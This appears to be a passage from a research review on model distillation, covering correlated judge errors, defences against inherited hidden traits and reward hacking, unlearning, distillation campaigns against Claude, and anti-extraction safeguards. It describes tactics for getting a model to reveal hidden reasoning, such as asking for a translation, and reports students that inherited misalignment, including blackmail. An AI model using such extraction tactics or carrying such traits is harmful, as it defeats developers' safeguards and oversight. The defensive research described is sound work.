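*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would be expected to agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even from different companies. A developer who picks the strongest available teachers is therefore likely to pick ones that make similar mistakes.

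Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of language models is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi}$$

The panel had nine judges from seven model families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

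The panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%. Giving more accurate judges more weight barely helped. Keeping only the best judge from each family didn't help much either, and it reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes.

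A panel still has some value when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the sentence task, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking one at random. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges were wrong in 9.1% of the cases where all nine gave the same verdict.

Low correlation between pairs of models doesn't rule out errors that all of them share. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs. Voting, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, could not give a right answer on those problems. In preference training, the equivalent would be a habit that every available teacher has, such as favouring long answers.

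### Distilling a family of reward models

Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) studied ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning as a defence against reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without giving better answers. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) applied ensembles to training on a fixed set of answers, as in DPO.

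They began with a weakness in DPO. If an answer wins the only comparison it appears in, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' probabilities grows, and it has no finite minimum. The penalty weight β slows this drift but doesn't stop it. Their remedy replaces the label with the difference between a reward model's scores, *r*, for the two answers:

$$L_{\text{reward}}=\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{p_S(y_1\mid x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{p_S(y_2\mid x)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

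If the reward model scores the first answer 2 points higher and β is 1, the student's loss is lowest when the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is about 7.4 (*e*²) times what it was under the reference model. Raising the ratio further increases the loss. The reward model can be much larger than the student, and the answer pairs need no separate labels.

This loss also teaches the student the reward model's mistakes. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version with several reward models, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, in which the student is judged by whichever model rates its improvement lowest:

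$$\max_{p_S}\,\min_i\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p_S}[r_i]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[r_i]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

Suppose two reward models both reward accuracy, but one adds a point for length and the other subtracts a point. Changing an answer's length raises one score and lowers the other, so the student gains only by becoming more accurate. If both models add a point for length, the student learns to write longer answers.

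The loss used in training is easier to compute but gives weaker protection. It takes the smallest of the *L*<sub>reward</sub> values across the reward models and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The student can then match whichever reward model is easiest. In the length example, it could learn how one model scores length instead of ignoring length. The two versions are equivalent only if the family of reward models includes every weighted average of its members.

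Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries, using one reward model as the oracle to relabel the preference pairs. They selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Across the oracle's labels, clearly longer summaries won 61% of the time, so sets that favoured short summaries misrepresented its preferences. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

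When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, every method that distilled a reward model beat DPO, and the ensemble generally did best. The student often matched a reward model with the opposite bias to the training data. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, a single reward model worked best.

The ensemble succeeded because its designers knew that length was the problem and varied it on purpose. An ensemble made from one reward model at different stages of training gave no improvement. Gains over DPO were also small on a helpfulness dataset with no added bias. The starting model lost to the ensemble's student in 65.8% of comparisons and to DPO's student in 64.2%.

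### One student, several specialist teachers

Work in 2026 has mainly used several teachers to combine skills. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Routing sends each prompt to one specialist teacher, while aggregation combines several teachers' evaluations of the same answer. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and notes that most versions use routing. Because routing has only one teacher score each answer, the other teachers can't offset its errors.

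In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn copies of one fine-tuned model into teachers of mathematics, instruction-following and software engineering. Another copy, the student, wrote its own answers, and the teacher for each subject scored them. On average, the student gained 94% of its teachers' improvement, compared with 88% for a model trained on all three subjects at once.

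These are gains in skill, and the tests did not measure harmful traits. Ma and colleagues found that a shared starting point was critical for stable training, but it also makes subliminal learning more likely.

The teachers may also have very unequal influence on the student. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) combined three similar teachers in a three-billion-parameter student, and the standard method recovered only 35.6% of the available improvement. Instruction-following suffered most because its answers were short. It made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens used to update the student. Balancing the subjects by tokens, giving more weight to those where the student was furthest behind, and refreshing out-of-date scores raised the recovery to 83.4%. Disagreement between the teachers did not appear to be the main problem. A safety teacher that mostly writes brief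 refusals could have little influence for the same reason, even if its judgements are good.

Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, describe a student with two teachers, one specialised in calling software tools and the other in answering directly. The student drifted towards the first teacher's habit. It called a tool in 14.2% of cases that needed a direct answer, compared with 4.9% for a model fine-tuned on both kinds of example. (An earlier version of the paper was titled *Behavior Leverage Imbalance in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*.)

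The cause was that each teacher, to save data, returned probabilities for only its 32 most probable tokens. The direct-answer teacher gave the token that opens a tool call almost no probability, so that token appeared in its list for only 0.4% of prompts. The list still covered 99.99% of the teacher's probability, but it gave the student no signal to make unwanted tool calls less likely, while the tool teacher kept making them more likely.

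Restoring the missing probability at the start of each answer hardly helped, because the student called tools later in the answer instead. Restoring it at every position cut unwanted calls to 3.7%, but the student then made 79.1% of the calls it should have made, down from 91.5%.

The same gap could affect alignment, because the first word of a dangerous answer may never appear in a well-aligned teacher's list of top tokens. Shen and colleagues found that a list combining the teacher's top 32 tokens with the student's included the tool-call token every time. Such a list also covers what the student is likely to write.

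Song and Zheng describe Δ-MOPD, a method that transfers only what training changed in each teacher. For each token, it subtracts the teacher's original raw score from the teacher's current one, then adds the difference to the student's original score. As with the advantage, this can leave out flaws the teacher had before that training, but it passes on any flaws the training introduced. If the teacher and student started as the same model, their original scores cancel and the student learns to match the teacher.

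### Keeping only what the teachers agree on

Guarding against a hidden trait requires a stricter rule than averaging. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer has datasets for the same task from several sources, and that some of the datasets may carry an unwanted trait. They fine-tune a separate teacher on each dataset, all from the same base model. They then generate new training answers using a rule that combines the teachers' probabilities at each token, and train a fresh copy of the base model on those answers.

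Suppose a user asks how to get healthier, and the next word of the answer could be "exercise", "sleep" or "fasting". One teacher has learned to recommend extreme fasting, and the other gives the same probabilities as the base model.

| | Exercise | Sleep | Fasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and sound teacher | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Faulty teacher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
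| Geometric mean | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A student trained to stay close to both teachers would end up with one of the two means, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Either mean would make fasting at least three times as likely as in the base model. The minimum rule takes the lowest probability any teacher gives each token, then rescales the results to add up to one. The base-relative rule changes a token's probability from the base model's value only if every teacher moved it in the same direction, and then uses the smallest of those changes.

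In one test, two teachers learned to end every answer with a joke, a behaviour the student was meant to keep. Each teacher also learned a preference for pandas or eagles from number sequences that never mentioned the animal. The base-relative student ended 86% of its answers with a joke. The two animal preferences together rose only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's rates.

A second test used four teachers that all learned to recognise the purpose of a user's request. One, two or three of them also learned from bad medical advice. The base-relative students recognised requests with about 87% accuracy, up from 65.8% for the base model, and gave bad advice in 2.5–5.0% of medical answers. This worked even with three faulty teachers, because one sound teacher could block a change. Each bad-advice rate comes from only 80 answers, but the contrast with a looser rule is clear. When only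 three teachers had to agree, the number of bad answers rose from 1 to 13 to 36 out of 80 as the number of faulty teachers rose from one to two to three.

Requiring every teacher to agree can also remove useful behaviour. When Narang and colleagues taught the joke to only three of four teachers, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers, while requiring only three to agree produced 104. A developer would have to guess how many teachers share the good behaviour and how many share the bad, without knowing what the bad behaviour is.

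Narang and colleagues stress that agreement among teachers does not prove them correct, and that one supplier could pose as several. If the base model already flatters users, every teacher may start with the habit, and the base-relative rule will restore it whenever the teachers disagree. The tests used artificial datasets whose faults were known and deliberately divided among the teachers. Real suppliers may all use text from the same few language models, and the results on correlated errors suggest that their faults would overlap.

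### Repairing a single teacher

A developer with only one teacher can try to repair it, for example with further preference training before distillation. Cha and Cho's students did better when the larger model was aligned first, but such training requires preference data that covers the fault. Cleaning up the teacher's written answers may not be enough, since Askin and colleagues' students also learned misalignment from the teacher's scores. Another option is to replace some of the teacher's answers with those of a second, honest teacher.

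Instructing the teacher to avoid the fault while it writes the training answers would take less work. Instructions can affect what a teacher passes on, as in Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment, but this doesn't mean that telling a teacher to avoid a habit it acquired in training would cancel that habit. Inoculation prompting, which Egan and colleagues list among existing defences, adds to the student's training examples an instruction that asks for the trait, so that the student will ideally show the trait only when given that instruction. Both approaches require the developer to know what the trait is.

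Egan and colleagues' own method does not. The teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each. The method assumes that a hidden trait changes every copy's parameters in nearly the same way, while the effect of useful skills varies from task to task. It therefore looks for the most consistent change:

$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

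Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the parameters, and *S* measures how much the changes vary between datasets. For example, four datasets might move the student by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, but the variance is only 0.01 for the trait and 9 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely in the direction of the trait.

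The developer can then exaggerate this change to see what it does, and remove it if it is harmful. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method found hidden animal preferences with no trait specified in advance, and removing them had almost no effect on the student's performance. However, the calculation always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find.

Egan and colleagues argue that when the method misses a trait because the trait passes unevenly to the student, the omission is mostly harmless, since the student won't show the trait reliably. This holds for a general preference but less for rare, serious behaviour. A student that blackmails only in unusual situations is still dangerous, and in the experiments with Gemini's answers, blackmail depended heavily on a small set of role-play prompts.

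### Suppressing an ability before distillation

Distillation can also make it harder to restore an ability that a developer has tried to remove. Unlearning methods usually fine-tune a model until it stops showing the ability, but the knowledge often remains in its parameters, and a little further training brings the ability back. In 2025, researchers tested whether a student trained only on such a model's outputs would acquire the hidden knowledge.

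One experiment suppressed Korean in a model that knew Korean and English. Another suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. In each, the researchers then trained a new, randomly initialized model to match the suppressed model's outputs. When they tried to teach the lost ability again, the new model learned it more slowly than the suppressed one did. In some cases it was nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the relevant data.

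Starting the student from random parameters was essential. In a separate test, the researchers trained two students to match a model that had never learned the ability. One student started from random parameters and the other from a model that already had the ability. Both ended up giving almost the same outputs as their teacher, but the second relearned the ability much faster than the first learned it. Testing a model's answers therefore can't show that an ability is gone.

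A complete restart takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried starting the student as a damaged copy of the suppressed model. They shrank its parameters, added random noise, and distilled until the student recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the abilities they wanted to keep. More damage required more computing and made the suppressed ability harder to restore, and the relationship was roughly linear. For a developer who already plans to distil a large model into a new small one, the suppression step is the main extra computation.

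The method depends on how well that first step works. One unlearning method suppressed multiplication and division poorly, and the distilled student relearned them quickly. In a test on hazardous knowledge with Gemma-2-2B, damaging the model and then distilling it made the knowledge harder to relearn, but the researchers had too little data and computing power to fully restore the model's other abilities.

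Removing an ability is a different problem from removing a goal. A developer can suppress a model's ability to multiply because multiplication problems reveal it, and can check the result by trying to teach the model to multiply again. A goal affects how a model uses abilities that it also needs for good purposes. For example, a model can use tact both to be honest and to flatter. If a teacher hides its goal, the developer also has no examples of what to suppress.

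The method can still limit the damage a bad goal could do, for example by removing knowledge of how to evade security controls. Starting the student from random parameters should also prevent most subliminal learning, although traits that pass between model families could still reach it. This protection is less certain when the student starts from a damaged copy of the teacher, because the copy keeps part of the teacher's parameters.

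### Cost and coverage

The remedies that need the fewest resources usually require the developer to know what is wrong with the teacher. Remedies that work without this knowledge need several teachers with different faults, or many training runs.

| Remedy | Faults it can address | Must the fault be known? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among several judges | Errors that differ between judges | No | Running every judge on every pair |
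| Family of reward models | A suspected bias, such as length | Yes, to vary it across the family | Training several reward models |
| Routed specialist teachers | Missing skills | Not designed for hidden faults | Training a teacher for each subject |
| Consensus decoding | Traits that too few teachers share | No | Training a teacher on each dataset and running them all to write the answers |
| Further preference training | Faults that the preference data covers | Usually | Preference data and training a large model |
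| Instructing the teacher | Faults it can avoid on request | Yes | Very little |
| Searching for a consistent parameter change | Traits that pass evenly through many datasets | No | Fine-tuning a copy of the student on each dataset |
| Suppression, then distillation | A specific ability | Yes | Distilling into a new or heavily damaged model |

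## What released models and access rules show

Developers of released models choose teachers partly for their quality and partly based on which ones they can legally and technically use. They usually report which teacher they used and how much the training stage added to the score, but they seldom test how a different teacher would have changed the result.

### Who supplied the preferences

Hugging Face's Zephyr-7B, released in October 2023, is an early example of distillation from stronger models. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback. Fine-tuning alone gave an MT-Bench score of 6.64, and adding DPO raised it to 7.00. DPO without fine-tuning reached only 4.76. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also judged the test, so some of the gain may reflect a closer match to GPT-4's preferences. The developers reported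 that removing the datasets' built-in safety behaviour raised the MT-Bench score, and warned that the model would probably produce harmful text on request.

Later releases relied less on closed judges and more on open or in-house models.

| Release | Teacher or judge | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B (2023) | GPT-4's ratings | DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4o's ratings | DPO |
| Small Qwen3 models (2025) | Larger Qwen3 models' answers and token probabilities | Distillation, in place of most later training |
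| SmolLM3 (2025) | Tülu 3's pairs, and Qwen3-32B's answers preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's | Preference training |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | The same two Qwen3 models, and a GPT judge | DPO |
| GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 (2026) | Several specialist teachers | On-policy distillation |

Lower computing requirements explain part of the shift to distillation. The Qwen team reported that on-policy distillation raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% and used about ten times as much computing. These scores show a gain in skill but provide little evidence about whether the student also acquired the teacher's preferences.

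The published list of teachers may also be incomplete. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges were aimed at skills such as coding and tool use, but DeepSeek's smaller campaign included two kinds of request that directly concern preferences. In one, Claude graded answers against a written scale, which made it a reward model. In the other, Claude wrote "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, Claude helped to create a censoring habit in a student that it did not have itself, because DeepSeek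 chose the prompts.

In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI extend the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but both came out months after R1's release in early 2025, so they could only have contributed to later versions. If the broader charge is true, a student trained on an open model's answers may be learning indirectly from a teacher that nobody has named.

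### Safety after distillation for reasoning

The best-known distilled reasoning models are the six that DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 worked solutions and other answers, without a reinforcement learning stage. In a 2025 safety assessment of R1, Zhou and colleagues found that distilled models were less safe than the safety-trained models they were fine-tuned from. In the 2026 comparison of reasoning students with ordinary instruction-tuned models, the students produced more stereotypes but had fewer leaks under a privacy attack.

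R1 may not have caused the loss, since at least three other explanations fit. One is that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, using ordinary instruction datasets. A student could therefore become less safe even with a perfectly safe teacher, because 800,000 examples of solving problems include few refusals.

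The starting models also differed. Only the largest student, with 70 billion parameters, began as a chat model with safety training. The other five began as base models without it. The eight-billion-parameter student and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained from the same base model, so a difference between them reflects both the safety training the student never received and the effect of learning from its teacher.

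Finally, the students may not have had an aligned teacher. According to DeepSeek's report, the company collected the 800,000 examples before R1's last round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The students' training data therefore did not reflect anything R1 learned in that round.

Separating these causes would require training three students from the same starting model on the same prompts. One would learn from R1's answers, one from a safer reasoning model's answers, and one from solutions that people wrote. If all three lost their refusals, the teacher would not be the cause. Repeating the test with a base model would show whether a teacher can add safety to a model that had none.

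Anthropic makes a related claim about the campaigns it describes, that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, but offers no test results. The claim is plausible because someone who collects answers about coding will collect few refusals, leaving the student few examples of caution to learn from. But in Askin and colleagues' work, aligned teachers restored good behaviour in misaligned students using only harmless prompts, so some caution might still pass on, at least between closely related models. A developer can also add safety training afterwards.

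### How teachers become unavailable

Contractual terms are the oldest barrier to distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic bar customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. Licences for open models vary. Meta's licence for Llama 3 barred using the model's outputs to improve other language models, but from Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allowed it if the new model's name begins with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation.

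Companies also retire models. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4.5 preview from developers in July 2025, less than five months after releasing it. A developer who had used it as a judge could keep the labels already collected, but could not collect more from the same model or check whether its labeling tendencies had caused an odd result.

Companies increasingly hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is the part distillers most want. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, written for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 许 (2026) reports Anthropic's own measurement of how much this reasoning helps a student. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower but still high enough to be useful.

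Distillers responded by trying to make Claude repeat its hidden reasoning, for example by asking for a translation of it. Anthropic now stops new developer accounts from editing the conversation history, which blocks one way of extracting the reasoning. It also prevents older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and a classifier blocks other attempts. According to 许, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than one request in 1,000, and Anthropic charges for the requests it blocks.

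Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that these methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the reduction is in reasoning tokens, with 10 to 100 times fewer extracted. The estimate can include only extraction that Anthropic recognises.

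Some outside evidence suggests that the barriers work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, and that one unnamed person attributed this partly to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model.

Governments have mostly not yet set binding rules on distillation itself. By late July 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*). In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a second bill, under which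 the US standards institute NIST would write guidance for companies. As of mid-October, the US had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Critics of the Act object that it relies on breaches of terms of service to define the offence. Those terms are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research, and many experiments on inherited traits depend on training students on other companies' models.

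### What each barrier takes away

The barriers remove different things, and preference training needs some of them more than others.

| Barrier | What the developer loses | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Terms against training on outputs | Lawful use of anything the model returns | Permissively licensed teachers, or training without a teacher |
| Text-only access | Token probabilities | Learning from answers and judgements |
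| Hidden reasoning | The steps behind an answer | Learning from final answers and judgements |
| Release of the finished version only | The advantage, which compares two versions of the teacher | Ordinary distillation |
| Different vocabulary | Direct comparison of token probabilities | Learning from text, or matching stretches of text |
| Retirement | New labels and repeat tests | Training on stored data |

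Hidden reasoning is less of an obstacle to distilling alignment than to distilling skill. A developer who wants to know which of two answers is better needs only the teacher's verdict, which paid services still return. For alignment, the services' contract terms are a bigger obstacle than the hidden reasoning.

Methods that use the teacher's probabilities are harder to apply with closed services. Gu and colleagues' PAD needs the teacher's probability for every token of an answer the student wrote, but closed services at best return probabilities for a few candidate tokens in their own answers. The other half of PAD's score comes from the teacher's multiple-choice judgements, which a developer could approximate by asking the same question many times and counting the replies. Those judgements accounted for most of the gain in Gu and colleagues' test, so a text-only version might keep much of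 the benefit, although nobody seems to have tried it.

### Matching different vocabularies

An open teacher can still be unusable if it splits text into different tokens from the student. According to *CTPD*, the only earlier study to use a teacher's internal probabilities for preference training was by Gao and colleagues, and it relied on the teacher and student sharing a vocabulary.

*CTPD* divides each answer into spans, ending one wherever the teacher and student both end a token. Suppose the teacher splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and the student splits it into "unhelp" and "ful". The only boundaries they share are the start and end of the word, so the whole word becomes one span. If the teacher gives its two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the span's probability is their product, 0.2. If the student gives its tokens probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, the span's probability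 is 0.1. Both probabilities are for the same text, so the method can compare them.

*CTPD* also uses the teacher as the reference model for DPO, in a version that has been fine-tuned but not trained on preferences. The weight that sets how strongly the student learns from each pair then depends on how far the teacher favours one answer over the other. When the student finds both answers equally likely and β is 0.1, the value *CTPD* uses, a pair's weight is 0.88 if the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers is 20, which is not extreme for long answers. If the teacher favours the rejected answer by the same amount, the weight is 0.12. The student therefore learns most from pairs where the teacher agrees with the label, so a bad teacher makes it learn little from correct labels that the teacher disagrees with. *CTPD* notes that a poor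 reference gives poor weights, but does not test a misaligned one.

The method also trains two more copies of the teacher, one with ordinary DPO and one with the preferences reversed, and uses the ratio of their probabilities to weight each span:

$$w=\exp\!\left(\mu\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{p_{+}}{p_{-}},\,-0.5,\,1.5\right)\right)$$

Here μ is 1 in preferred answers and −1 in rejected ones. A span to which the ordinary copy assigns twice the probability that the reversed copy does gets a weight of 2 in a preferred answer and 0.5 in a rejected one, so a good sentence inside a bad answer loses less probability. As with Gao and colleagues' advantage, the signal comes from a difference between two versions of the teacher. The developer must be able to retrain the teacher to produce these versions, so *CTPD* doesn't help with closed models, although it removes the vocabulary barrier.

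The tests used UltraFeedback pairs and averaged six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen2.5-14B as teacher | Llama-3.2-1B, with Qwen2.5-7B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Student before | 62.99 | 40.67 |
| Fine-tuning | 64.54 | 41.35 |
| Best earlier cross-vocabulary distillation | 64.58 | 41.40 |
| DPO | 65.64 | 41.68 |
| DPO with token weights | 66.16 | 42.60 |
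| *CTPD* | 67.42 | 43.26 |
| Teacher | 75.74 | 71.95 |

The larger student closed 35% of the gap to its teacher and the smaller one 8%, which again suggests that small size itself limits a student's gains. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark closest to alignment, the larger student closed 75% of the gap and the smaller one 46%, compared with 52% and 22% with ordinary DPO.

Most of the improvement depended on using the teacher as the reference. When the student was the reference instead, the larger model averaged 65.27, slightly below ordinary DPO. *CTPD* reports no win rates or chat scores, so its results don't measure which answers people prefer. The students also relied on a closed judge as well as an open teacher, because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback.

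### Reasoning rewritten to resist copying

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would make an accessible teacher less useful without the student's developer knowing. Zhan and colleagues showed that further training can make a teacher undistillable. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) get a similar effect without changing the teacher.

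The teacher, a seven-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, solves a problem as usual. A second model then rewrites the solution and keeps the final answer. To find the best instruction for the rewriter, Ma and colleagues had another model propose wordings, trained three small test students on the results, and kept the wordings that hurt them most. The winner asks for an esoteric, formal and densely technical style. This table gives students' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

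| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 30.1% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| Rewritten reasoning | 5.9% | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| Final answers only | 4.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

Rewriting the teacher's solutions did little harm to paying users. The teacher's accuracy rose by about three points because the rewriter, a 120-billion-parameter model, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. A judge model rated the quality of the rewritten solutions at 3.83 out of five, against 4.01 for the originals. When the teacher rewrote its own solutions, its accuracy stayed about the same and the Llama-3.2-3B student still lost 27.5 points. Distillers could not undo the damage by discarding the reasoning or by paraphrasing the text, which made students worse.

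These are losses of skill, and Ma and colleagues did not measure alignment. They mainly tested plain fine-tuning, but students lost even more accuracy under a distillation method that gives extra weight to the most informative steps. The rewriting preserves the final answer, so it would probably have little effect on a developer who uses the teacher only as a judge. Altered verdicts would harm such a developer, because they would make a good teacher systematically wrong. According to the advisory, distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A developer who doesn't run these checks might blame a student's size when it fails to improve.

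### Tracing a student's teacher

The same rewriting can also mark a student, but only if the teacher's owner plants the mark in advance. Ma and colleagues hid an arbitrary equation in 10% of the solutions. Using five questions, they detected it in 100% of trials with an eight-billion-parameter Llama student, 98% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 55% with Llama-3.2-3B. With 20 questions, the rate for Llama-3.2-3B rose to 99%. False alarms stayed at or below 2%.

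Without a watermark, it is hard to tell from a student's text which model taught it. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the output of five open models and tried to identify each student's teacher. Similar wording was not a reliable clue. On one set of science questions, a student of Llama-3-8B wrote answers closer in wording to those of Llama-3-70B than to its own teacher's. Teachers also did not consistently assign the highest probability to their own students' text.

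Grammar worked better for identifying a student's teacher. Wadhwa and colleagues reduced text to sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and verb, and trained a classifier on the teachers' most common patterns. Applied to students' text, it picked the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy using short sequences of words was 44–68%.

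An error rate of at least 29% is high for a test in which the true teacher is always one of five known candidates. A released model may have had several teachers, or one that nobody has listed as a candidate, and later training may hide the traces. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge all these limits. Even a correct match would show only where a student's phrasing came from, and its harmful habits could have another source. Anthropic's attributions in February relied on account records such as IP addresses and request metadata, which outside researchers do not have.
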